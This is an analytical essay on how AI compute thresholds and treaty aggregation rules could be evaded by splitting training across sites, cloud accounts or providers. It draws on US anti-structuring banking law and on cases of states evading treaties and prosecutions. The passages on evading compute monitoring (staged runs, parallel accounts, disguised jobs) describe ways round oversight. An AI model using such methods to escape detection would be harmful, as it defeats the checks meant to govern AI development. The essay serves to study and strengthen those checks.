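# Anti-structuring rules when the state is the evader, and what aggregation rules still do in an AI treaty

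## Compute thresholds, splitting, and rules that count sites together

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or ban applies. The European Union and some American states use thresholds to pick out the AI developers who must report to a regulator or publish safety plans, and some researchers have proposed a treaty that would use them to limit how large an AI system any country may train. Anyone can try to evade a threshold by dividing one large activity into several small ones. A prosecutor may be able to charge a company that does this, but under a treaty the evader may be a government, which controls the sites, records, witnesses and prosecutors. Much then depends on the treaty's rules about which sites inspectors count together.

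### Operations and capacity

People who work on AI policy use "compute" for two quantities. One is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other is the capacity of a group of chips, or cluster, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled, which makes capacity the car's speed.

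Most existing laws set their thresholds by the number of operations used in a training run. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider then takes on extra duties, though it may contest the presumption. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

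Thresholds on capacity are rarer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one threshold of each kind. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. While it was in force, a company with 60,000 H100s in one city and 60,000 in another did not have to report either cluster, because the order did not add data centres together.

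Counting operations suits regulators because a developer can estimate the number before training and an outsider can check it afterwards. A run large enough to cross the threshold also costs millions of dollars, so the rules don't affect university groups and small companies. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that this has had the same effect as doubling training budgets every nine months. It therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it.

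### Adding up and punishing

Structuring means splitting an activity into pieces so that each stays below a threshold. The term comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. Lawmakers have two tools against this, which people often conflate when discussing AI rules.

An aggregation rule determines which separate items count together toward a threshold. An anti-structuring offence is a domestic law that punishes a person or firm for structuring. Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. American rules combine one person's cash deposits within a business day, so a bank that knows of both deposits must add them and file a report, even if the customer had never heard of the threshold. If the customer instead deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday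 to avoid a report, the bank owes no report under the daily rule, but the customer has committed a crime. Applying the aggregation rule requires only the amounts, the dates and the name on the account, while convicting the customer requires proof of purpose and a prosecutor willing to bring the case.

AI law already contains aggregation rules, though mostly for stages of work on one model. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's rule also counts other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original run, and the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. The same model can therefore fall below a threshold under one counting method and above it under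 another, even if nobody has split anything on purpose.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to avoid oversight, and they find that training across dispersed sites has become more feasible. In principle, dispersal does not affect a threshold on operations, since a run of 10^24 FLOP is the same size in one building as in fifty. It does matter for a threshold on capacity, because only the aggregation rule determines whether fifty buildings count as one cluster or fifty.

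### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a detailed draft treaty that would limit AI computing. The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the arrangement, and other states would join as parties.

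The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need monitoring and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, while smaller runs need neither. The draft also bans additional training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. These thresholds are low compared with existing laws and models. The ban on training starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers extra duties in Europe and a hundredth of the California threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded the limit. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account for general readers, counts about 30 models that had passed even 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

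The draft also sets a capacity threshold. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, which the draft puts at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

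All this is a proposal that no government has adopted, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence. In it, the drafters wrote that they were not policymakers and not well versed in international law. When the report appeared again in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The draft is nevertheless a useful worked example because it gives specific numbers and clauses where most proposals state general aims.

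### Where governments stand in December 2026

No treaty limiting AI compute is in force, and no government has publicly announced negotiations on one. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They plan to use it to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the path to a treaty that MIRI imagines, states open channels between officials before they bargain over limits on training.

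Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a later interview in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement, and it mentions no limit on training or chips. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad through its own export controls, which do not require the United States to limit its own computing in return. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites a proposal for mutual limits from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly.

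Britain has the most ambitious official plan of the autumn. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four limits compute, though a compute threshold could be added later, for instance to decide which developers must report. The plan also depends on other governments, and Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs the support of the United States and China.

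### Six hundred sites of fifteen

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the ban at 10^24 FLOP are meant to work as a pair, and a short calculation connects them:

time needed = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues apply this to 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. Such a cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring limit in about a week, but reaching the ban limit would be impractical. The 16-chip threshold is also a compromise with what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to locate, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They acknowledge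 that the threshold might have to fall to 8 chips.

The two-year estimate holds only if the 16 chips work alone. A hypothetical state, party to a treaty with the draft's numbers, has 600 undeclared sites, meaning places with AI chips that its government has not reported to the inspectors. Each site has 15 H100-equivalents, one below the threshold, and together they have 9,000. The table compares the state's total capacity with that of a single cluster at the threshold, using the same assumptions about speed. The times of 7.3 days and 2 years come from Scher and colleagues, and the others are scaled from them.

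| Size of training run | What the size triggers | 16 H100s | 9,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring under the MIRI draft | 7.3 days | 19 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft's ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft's ban on all training | 2 years | 1.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties under the EU AI Act | 20 years | 13 days |
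| 10^26 FLOP | Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 200 years | 130 days |

The last column is a lower bound because it assumes that the 600 sites work together without loss. Slow links between them would waste some of their capacity, perhaps a great deal, but even if 95 per cent were wasted, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 26 days. A threshold of 8 would not help much by itself either, since the state could divide the same chips among more sites.

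Whether this state has broken the treaty by holding the chips depends on how they are counted. If the threshold is 16 per site and there is no aggregation rule, all 600 of the state's small sites are lawful. A training run above 10^24 FLOP would be a breach however many buildings it used, if inspectors could show that it happened. The MIRI draft addresses splitting with clauses on networked chips and on dispersal. A treaty could also cap the total that a state may hold outside declared sites, however the state divides it. If that cap were 2,000 H100-equivalents, this state would be 7,000 over, and nobody would have to show why it chose sites of 15. An anti-structuring offence in the state's own criminal code might cover the same conduct on paper, but the prosecutors who would bring the charge work for the government that built the sites.

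## How an anti-structuring offence constrains a firm

Since 1986, American law has made it a crime to split cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them. Prosecutors have used the offence against swindlers and drug dealers, and tax investigators have used it against restaurants and corner shops. These cases show what an anti-structuring offence needs to work against a private person or firm. Some researchers would like to set up the same kind of system for AI computing.

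### The report and the crime of avoiding it

The duty to report cash transactions over $10,000 comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The bank sends the Treasury a currency transaction report, and the customer files nothing. The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that regulators had not changed it. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000.

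The daily aggregation rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, covers withdrawals as well as deposits. A bank's domestic branches count together, and cash that arrives over a weekend counts toward the next business day. But the rule only adds up transactions within a single business day, and it doesn't require a bank to count a customer's deposits at other banks.

Customers exploited those gaps, and for a time some federal appeals courts held that this was no crime, which hampered cases against people laundering drug money. Congress created the offence in response, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, nobody may structure a transaction, or cause a bank to omit a required report or file a false one, to evade the reporting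 requirement. Attempting any of these is also illegal, as is helping someone else to structure. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Causing a bank to omit a report and structuring are separate charges, and which one fits depends on the aggregation rule. The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Zayas*, reproduced by FindLaw, gives an example. In December 2018 an 87-year-old woman wired $25,000 to Matthew Zayas's account after a caller posing as her grandson persuaded her to. Zayas withdrew $8,000 in cash that day, then $8,100 and $8,500 the next day at different branches. The second day's withdrawals came to $16,600, so the bank owed a report, and prosecutors charged Zayas with trying to make the bank omit it. The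 jury convicted him on that count but acquitted him of money laundering, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. If Zayas had spread the withdrawals over three days, the right charge would have been structuring, in a form that some courts call "perfect structuring".

### Proving what the customer had in mind

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant split the cash, knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. For a few months in 1994, they also had to prove that the defendant knew splitting the cash was illegal.

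Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. A week after running up the debt, he returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff told him they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without a report. They lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. He admitted that he did this to avoid the reports, but said in his defence that he had not known it was illegal.

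The court agreed with him by five votes to four. The penalty clause at the time applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". The offence already required intent to evade the report, so Justice Ginsburg reasoned that "willfully" had to add something, and she took it to mean knowledge that structuring was unlawful. She also doubted that structuring was obviously wrong. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and others might keep their deposits small because they feared burglars or wanted to hide money from a former spouse.

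Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought that anyone who knows about the reports and deliberately avoids them has had fair warning that the law regulates large cash transactions. He predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer the defendant's knowledge from conduct, as they did in other cases.

Events in the following months supported Blackmun's position. Investigators had generally not gathered evidence that their suspects knew structuring was a crime, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began to petition the courts. In September 1994, Congress gave structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that a defendant meant to evade the report, but not that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

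### Seizing lawfully earned money

The change made convictions easier and left Ginsburg's shopkeeper open to prosecution. The offence doesn't require the money to come from crime. The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a court procedure against the property itself that needs no conviction. Investigators need only probable cause to seize an account, but the government must show that a violation is more likely than not before it can keep the money.

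The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power from 2012 to 2014. Its report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), covers 278 sampled investigations in which the auditors could trace the money's source. The source was legal in 252 of them. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases, and the auditors found no offence except the alleged structuring in the other 231. The government kept $17.1 million from those 231 cases.

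Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits or withdrawals, and they usually asked the owner for an explanation only after they had seized the money. Owners offered realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered them. Only one owner of lawfully earned money pursued the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed too late. The agencies also had a financial interest, since those that helped in an investigation could ask for up to 80 per cent of the proceeds.

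Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* names some of the owners, including Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and lost $33,000 to a seizure in 2013. After press reports on such cases, the IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop pursuing lawfully earned money unless the circumstances were exceptional, and the Justice Department adopted similar limits in 2015. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes the head of IRS investigations as insisting that his staff had never broken the law, and he was probably right about the law as it then stood. The IRS later wrote to about 1,900 owners who might have a claim, and the Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it had reviewed petitions for the return of money in 256 court cases.

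In July 2019, Congress barred the IRS from seizing structured money unless it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide some other crime. An owner who promptly asks for a hearing must get one within 30 days or get the money back. The limit applies only to seizures by the IRS, so structuring lawfully earned cash to avoid a report is still a crime.

These problems all arise because the offence, unlike the aggregation rule, requires someone to decide why the customer split the money. The offence reaches much further than the rule, across days and across banks. But requiring strict proof of purpose lets evaders such as Ratzlaf go free, and guessing the purpose from the pattern of deposits catches people such as Hinders.

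### What the offence depends on

The evidence against Zayas came almost entirely from the bank. Its database recorded each withdrawal, its tellers had checked his driving licence or debit card, its cameras had photographed him, and its financial crimes staff began investigating the account within weeks. The bank had no stake in the fraud and faced penalties for failing to report.

Investigators also need to be able to get evidence from unwilling people. The Treasury can examine a bank's records and, in civil enforcement, summon its employees to testify under oath. If a witness refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to compel an answer. In criminal cases, a grand jury can demand documents. The prosecutors, judge and jury don't work for the suspect. Finally, the state must be able to enforce a penalty by imprisoning a person or seizing an account.

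A bank need not report cash transactions with a federal, state or local government department, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions of exempt persons* (2013). The statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, requires the Treasury to grant this exemption. A department can therefore move any amount of cash through its account without triggering a currency transaction report. Other banks and companies with listed shares are also exempt, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide from the American bank regulators, so the exemption is not a special privilege of the state. But the system collects information for the government about other people, and its designers don't seem to have been looking for evasion by the government itself.

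### When evasion is a bad bet

A simple inequality expresses how these institutions deter a firm:

p × q × L > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the structuring, q is the chance that detection leads to a penalty, L is what the firm then loses, and G is what it gains by structuring. The left side is the average loss. If it exceeds the gain, a firm that cares only about average profit will not structure. The inequality assumes that the firm keeps its gain even when caught. A penalty that also took away the gain would deter more.

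Suppose that a firm could gain $10 million by structuring, that it has an even chance of being caught, that nine detected cases in ten end in a penalty, and that the penalty is $100 million. Then p = 0.5, q = 0.9, L = 100 and G = 10, so

0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45

The average loss is four and a half times the gain, so the firm would be foolish to structure its activity. The margin is wide enough that, with the other numbers unchanged, structuring would start to pay only if the chance of detection fell below about 11 per cent, the chance of a penalty after detection below 20 per cent, or the penalty below about $22 million.

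Because the terms multiply, though, a low value for one can offset high values for the others. Suppose a ruling like *Ratzlaf* made convictions harder to win and q fell to 0.15. The average loss would drop to $7.5 million, less than the gain, even if investigators caught just as many firms and the penalty on paper stayed the same. Raising the penalty can make up for some of this drop, but a firm can't lose more than its assets.

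The inequality also leaves out people who are not trying to evade anything. A restaurant owner who keeps deposits small for an ordinary reason has almost nothing to gain from avoiding a report, and may not know that she is running a risk. Treating every suspicious pattern as proof would raise p and deter more evaders, but it would also hurt more people like her.

### Cloud providers in the place of banks

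For AI computing, the nearest thing to a bank is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its data centres. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for these companies to spot customers who split a training run. Their proposal mainly affects p, since customers who fail the checks are marked for inspection and the law determines what happens next.

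Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. Without reading a customer's code or data, providers already record how many chips the customer rents and for how long, how much data passes between machines, and how much enters or leaves the data centre. They also know who their customers are, at least well enough to bill them. Developers are also in a hurry. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody would want to spend more than 18 months training a leading model. They would count their method a success if it forced evaders to take three years or more, because other developers would have moved ahead by then.

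A customer could evade a threshold on operations by training a model in stages, saving the partly trained model after each job and loading it into the next, perhaps at another provider. Several accounts could also each train a copy of the model at the same time on different data and regularly exchange updates. Or a customer could disguise training as other work, such as simulating weather or running a finished model.

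The proposal's first step is to sort each job by its total operations, its speed in operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines. A job is classed as training if it reaches the set level on all three measures or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that reaches only some of the levels is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is cleared. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the level for total operations a hundred times lower, at 10^24, because small jobs may turn out to be parts of a larger one. They argue that disguising a job does little to defeat these tests, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the arithmetic that training requires.

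The second step is an aggregation rule in software. For each customer, the program takes the jobs that might be training and totals those that ran one after another, then those that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combinations of the two. It marks the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs only about 10^18 operations per second, roughly what 1,000 H100 chips can do at their peak. A customer who trains in stages therefore gains nothing by making the stages shorter, since each stage still has to run fast for the whole run to finish in time.

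Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments about each kind of evasion, but they ran no experiments and leave providers to choose several of the levels later, so nobody yet knows how many evaders it would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag. It could flag many innocent customers, because a company that runs a popular chatbot uses enormous amounts of computing without training anything and would easily reach the levels for total operations and speed. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and an inspection is much milder than a seizure. Even so, the IRS cases show the harm that can result when officials stop investigating once they find a pattern.

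Parallel training is harder to detect. Copies of a model that train together normally exchange about as much data as the model itself contains after every step, which a provider could hardly miss. Newer methods exchange updates much less often, and they cut traffic about 500-fold in the experiments from 2023 and 2024 that Seferis and Fist cite. But those experiments used only four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of leading developers. Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold cut would leave regular and visible traffic at full scale. They concede that their method would fail if the parts could train with almost no contact, for instance as separate specialist models that the developer merges at the end. Kryś, Sharma and Egan found in 2025 that training across dispersed sites had become more feasible, so the older experiments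 are not much reassurance.

If a customer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among 200 parallel accounts over 18 months, each account would perform 5 × 10^23 operations, half the suggested level, at about a hundredth of the speed that attracts attention. Only the link-speed test could then bring those jobs into the sum. Seferis and Fist recognise that many small pieces would be harder to find than a few large ones, and suggest that checks built into the chips might become necessary.

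### Customers who use several providers

Ratzlaf went to a different bank for each cheque, so no bank had a total to report. A developer can do the same with cloud providers. Suppose it uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, in three equal stages at three companies. Each company sees 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold in California and New York. A provider might flag its own stage for speed, but it could not tell from its own records that the whole run exceeded the threshold.

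Seferis and Fist deal with this by assuming that providers report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central regulator. They acknowledge that this happens only in part today. They think the technical side is easy, because the data already exist and providers could exchange coded identifiers instead of customers' names. The politics are harder, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure and a body to run it. They suggest that providers might share information voluntarily in the meantime. But providers compete for the same customers, and one that refused to share would appeal to anyone with something to hide.

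Sharing reports works only if they identify each customer in the same way. The program adds up jobs by customer, so a developer that rents through three subsidiaries looks like three customers unless someone has checked who owns them. When a company runs parallel jobs at different providers, each provider sees data leaving or arriving, and somebody has to match the outgoing traffic at one with the incoming traffic at another. Banking law partly addresses this problem because the structuring offence covers transactions at any number of banks. Once investigators have a suspect, they can gather records from all the banks involved. Until then, they depend on each bank noticing something odd on its own.

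Some developers have enough money to build their own data centres and train there instead of renting computing power, whereas a bank's customer can hardly act as its own bank. Such a developer keeps the records that an outside provider would have kept, so any report to a regulator comes from the firm under suspicion. An investigator can still demand those records and question the staff under oath if a court will enforce the demand.

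## Why the same offence does not constrain a state that is evading

When a government, rather than a company, runs the data centres, the investigator who demands the records and the court that enforces the demand work for the same state as the suspect. A treaty could require every party to make structuring a crime, and a party could comply by copying the American statute almost word for word, but the statute would do very little to constrain a government that had decided to cheat.

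### Two senses of "bind"

People say that a treaty "binds" a state in two senses, which are easy to confuse. In law, a treaty binds every state that has joined it. Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and under Article 27 a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Suppose a treaty forbids a state to hold 9,000 H100-equivalents at undeclared sites, and the state's highest court rules that holding them at 600 undeclared sites with 15 each is lawful under national statutes. The state is still in breach. It would also be in breach if its parliament had never enacted an offence that the treaty required.

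A rule constrains a state only if the state acts differently because of it. A treaty constrains a government that would otherwise have built the 600 sites and now doesn't, but not one that builds them anyway.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons outright, and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records. It then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Article IV of the convention required each party to prohibit and prevent this work on its own territory, so the Soviet government was legally required to stop a programme it was running itself.

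The legal duty still has some value, because it lets other parties treat the conduct as a breach and respond to it. But an anti-structuring offence is also meant to deter evasion, and it deters a firm by making the expected penalty greater than the expected gain.

### The argument

The case that it cannot do the same against an evading state has four premises:

1. An offence constrains an offender only if someone able and willing to enforce it can reach that offender.
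2. Inside a state, the people who could do this, such as police, prosecutors and judges, answer to the state.
3. A government that is running the evasion will not turn them on itself.
4. No outside body has equal power on the state's territory without the state's consent.

If all four are true, the offence does not constrain that state.

The inequality for firms, p × q × L > G, gives the same result. Take the earlier example's $10 million gain, even chance of detection and $100 million penalty, but suppose that the evader is a government that controls its own prosecutors, so that q, the chance of a penalty after detection, is only 1 per cent:

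0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5

The average loss is half a million dollars, a twentieth of the gain. Even if detection were certain, that loss would only double. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to restore deterrence, and even then the state as a whole would lose nothing, because a fine on a ministry moves money from one government account to another.

This reasoning covers only punishment under the state's own law. Other governments may discover the sites and respond in ways that harm the state, but they can do so whether or not it has an anti-structuring offence. The premises are also weaker than they first appear, and the rest of the argument depends on how far each one is true.

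### Officials who obey without an enforcer

Many people obey the law when nobody is watching. If the work is a crime, an engineer might refuse to install chips at a secret site, and a ministry's lawyer might refuse to approve the purchase. Both could cite the statute when they refuse. The chance of such refusals is probably the best argument for requiring the offence even in states that other parties don't trust. But a government chooses the staff of a secret programme, and it can show them a decree or a legal opinion that authorises the work.

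A later government may also prosecute the offence. Argentina's military rulers granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, shortly before they gave up power. The new elected congress annulled it that December, and in 1985 a civilian court convicted five former commanders. An official who helps split a computing cluster might therefore worry about being prosecuted later.

That worry would deter a few people, though it depends on a change of government that may never come. AI training is also fast. The hypothetical state with 600 sites could finish a banned run in less than a month. A trial ten years later would punish the officials but would not undo the training. To protect the treaty, an enforcer has to act within weeks or months.

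### Courts, rivals and witnesses

The claim that enforcers "answer to the state" treats the state as one person. Many countries have judges whom the government can't dismiss and prosecutors who investigate ministers. In October 1973, President Nixon had a special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed for demanding recordings of White House conversations. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order. A public outcry forced Nixon to accept another special prosecutor, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes. He obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later.

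It isn't obvious why Nixon obeyed the court, since he commanded an army and it had none. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) uses this kind of puzzle to answer the familiar complaint that international law has no authority above the state to make a powerful state comply. Goldsmith and Levinson point out that constitutional law has the same gap, because the only people a constitutional court can send against a determined government work for that government. They therefore group the two together as "public law", which both creates state institutions and governs them, in contrast to the ordinary law that a state applies to private people. Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan* (2024) returns to the comparison.

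A footnote in the 2009 article places criminal law applied to officials between the two groups. A legislature can write a criminal statute clearly and amend it, so people argue less about where the rule comes from or whether the state has accepted it. But there is still no enforcer above the state. The same is true of an anti-structuring offence when the offender is a government. The text might be identical to the one prosecutors use against a drug dealer, but they would be applying it to their own employer.

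The comparison also shows that the four-premise argument can prove too much. Governments often obey constitutions, so the lack of a superior enforcer can't by itself show that a rule will fail. Something else must sometimes make governments comply. In Nixon's case it was a hostile Congress with the power to impeach him, a press that kept publishing, and allies who deserted him once the tapes came out. All of them needed to know what he had done, and many stood to gain from exposing it.

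A secret AI programme would be a harder case. The government could classify it, and opposition leaders who learned of it might approve because they believed that a rival country was cheating too. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China.

Secrecy can keep a case out of court. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the challengers could not prove that the government had monitored them. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about several programmes, including one that collected the telephone records of millions of Americans. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the telephone programme, and Congress voted the next month to end the bulk collection. So American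 institutions did constrain the government once an insider had supplied the facts. Prosecutors charged Snowden, who has lived in Russia ever since, but they did not charge anyone for running the programme.

Soviet insiders had even less recourse, because they could not take what they knew to a Soviet prosecutor. Western governments had suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme at least since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, was the first senior scientist to describe the programme from the inside. He defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

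Rival agencies can also expose a government, often for reasons of their own. In December 2013, Turkish police arrested dozens of people in a corruption investigation, including the sons of three cabinet ministers and the general manager of Halkbank, a large state-owned bank. The government called the investigation an attempted coup by followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen within the police and judiciary. It reassigned hundreds of police officers within weeks and took the case away from the prosecutors who had started it. A new prosecutor dropped the charges in October 2014.

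The government may have been right that a rival faction was behind the investigation, but the arrests still show that a state's enforcers don't always do what its leaders want, and the months that followed show how quickly leaders can replace them. The two premises about domestic enforcers therefore hold to varying degrees. They hold almost completely for a secret programme in a state without independent institutions. In a more open state they could fail, but probably only after someone had leaked the facts, which might be too late for an AI treaty.

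### Prosecuting a state's bank abroad

Halkbank is also the best test of whether a foreign prosecutor can replace a domestic one. In 2019, American prosecutors charged the bank itself with helping Iran evade American sanctions. They accused it of secretly transferring $20 billion in restricted funds, converting oil revenue into gold and cash, and inventing food shipments to justify the payments (Cohen and Ward, 2026, *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case*). The indictment alleged that senior Turkish officials had helped. Halkbank pleaded not guilty.

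Turkey's sovereign wealth fund owns most of Halkbank's shares, and the bank argued that an arm of a foreign state is immune from prosecution. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S., aka Halkbank v. United States* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected the part of this argument that relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The act gives foreign states and their companies immunity from some lawsuits, but the court held that it covers only civil cases. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider an immunity that judges had developed before the act.

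The Second Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in New York, found that this older immunity didn't protect Halkbank either. It distinguished a state's commercial business from its work as a government. Earlier courts had granted immunity to Mexico's national railways, which the government ran much like the post office, but had refused it to a mining company majority-owned by France. Halkbank's alleged crimes were commercial. The judges also deferred to the American government, which had shown by bringing charges that it opposed immunity for the bank. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds for the Government in Halkbank Remand* suggests that the deference may not have mattered, because the older law led to the same result. In October 2025 the Supreme Court let the ruling stand.

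By then the prosecutors had won the main legal argument. A state-owned company can face criminal charges abroad, which is a real but narrow exception to the premise that no outside body has a domestic enforcer's power. Nobody in the case disputed that the United States would not prosecute Turkey itself, and the prosecutors conceded that doing so would go against the common law. A defence ministry that trains AI models in its own buildings is more like the Mexican railways than a bank serving customers. Foreign prosecutors also need a link to their own country's law. According to the indictment, Halkbank had moved Iranian money through the American financial system and lied to the US Treasury. A government that trains models at home, on chips it already owns, might create no such link.

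Even with jurisdiction, the prosecutors couldn't reach everyone. By the time of the 2023 ruling, they had convicted two people, one of them a former Halkbank executive, but several other defendants were still at large, including the former general manager whom Turkish police had arrested in 2013.

Diplomacy then ended the case. President Erdogan said in October 2025 that President Trump had told him "the Halkbank problem is finished for us". The two sides announced a settlement in March 2026. Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime, but it agreed to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and to let a monitor review its compliance. The Justice Department said dropping the case would help curb support for Iran. The monitor, Ernst & Young, found no violations after 90 days, and prosecutors then asked the judge to dismiss the charges.

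*Judge to weigh US deal to end Halkbank prosecution* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, American judges have little discretion to reject such deals. An advocacy group had written to the judge urging him to ask why there was no financial penalty, but he did not raise the question at a hearing in March. *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes the bank's statement that the court approved the dismissal on 17 June. The case ended without a jury deciding whether Halkbank was guilty.

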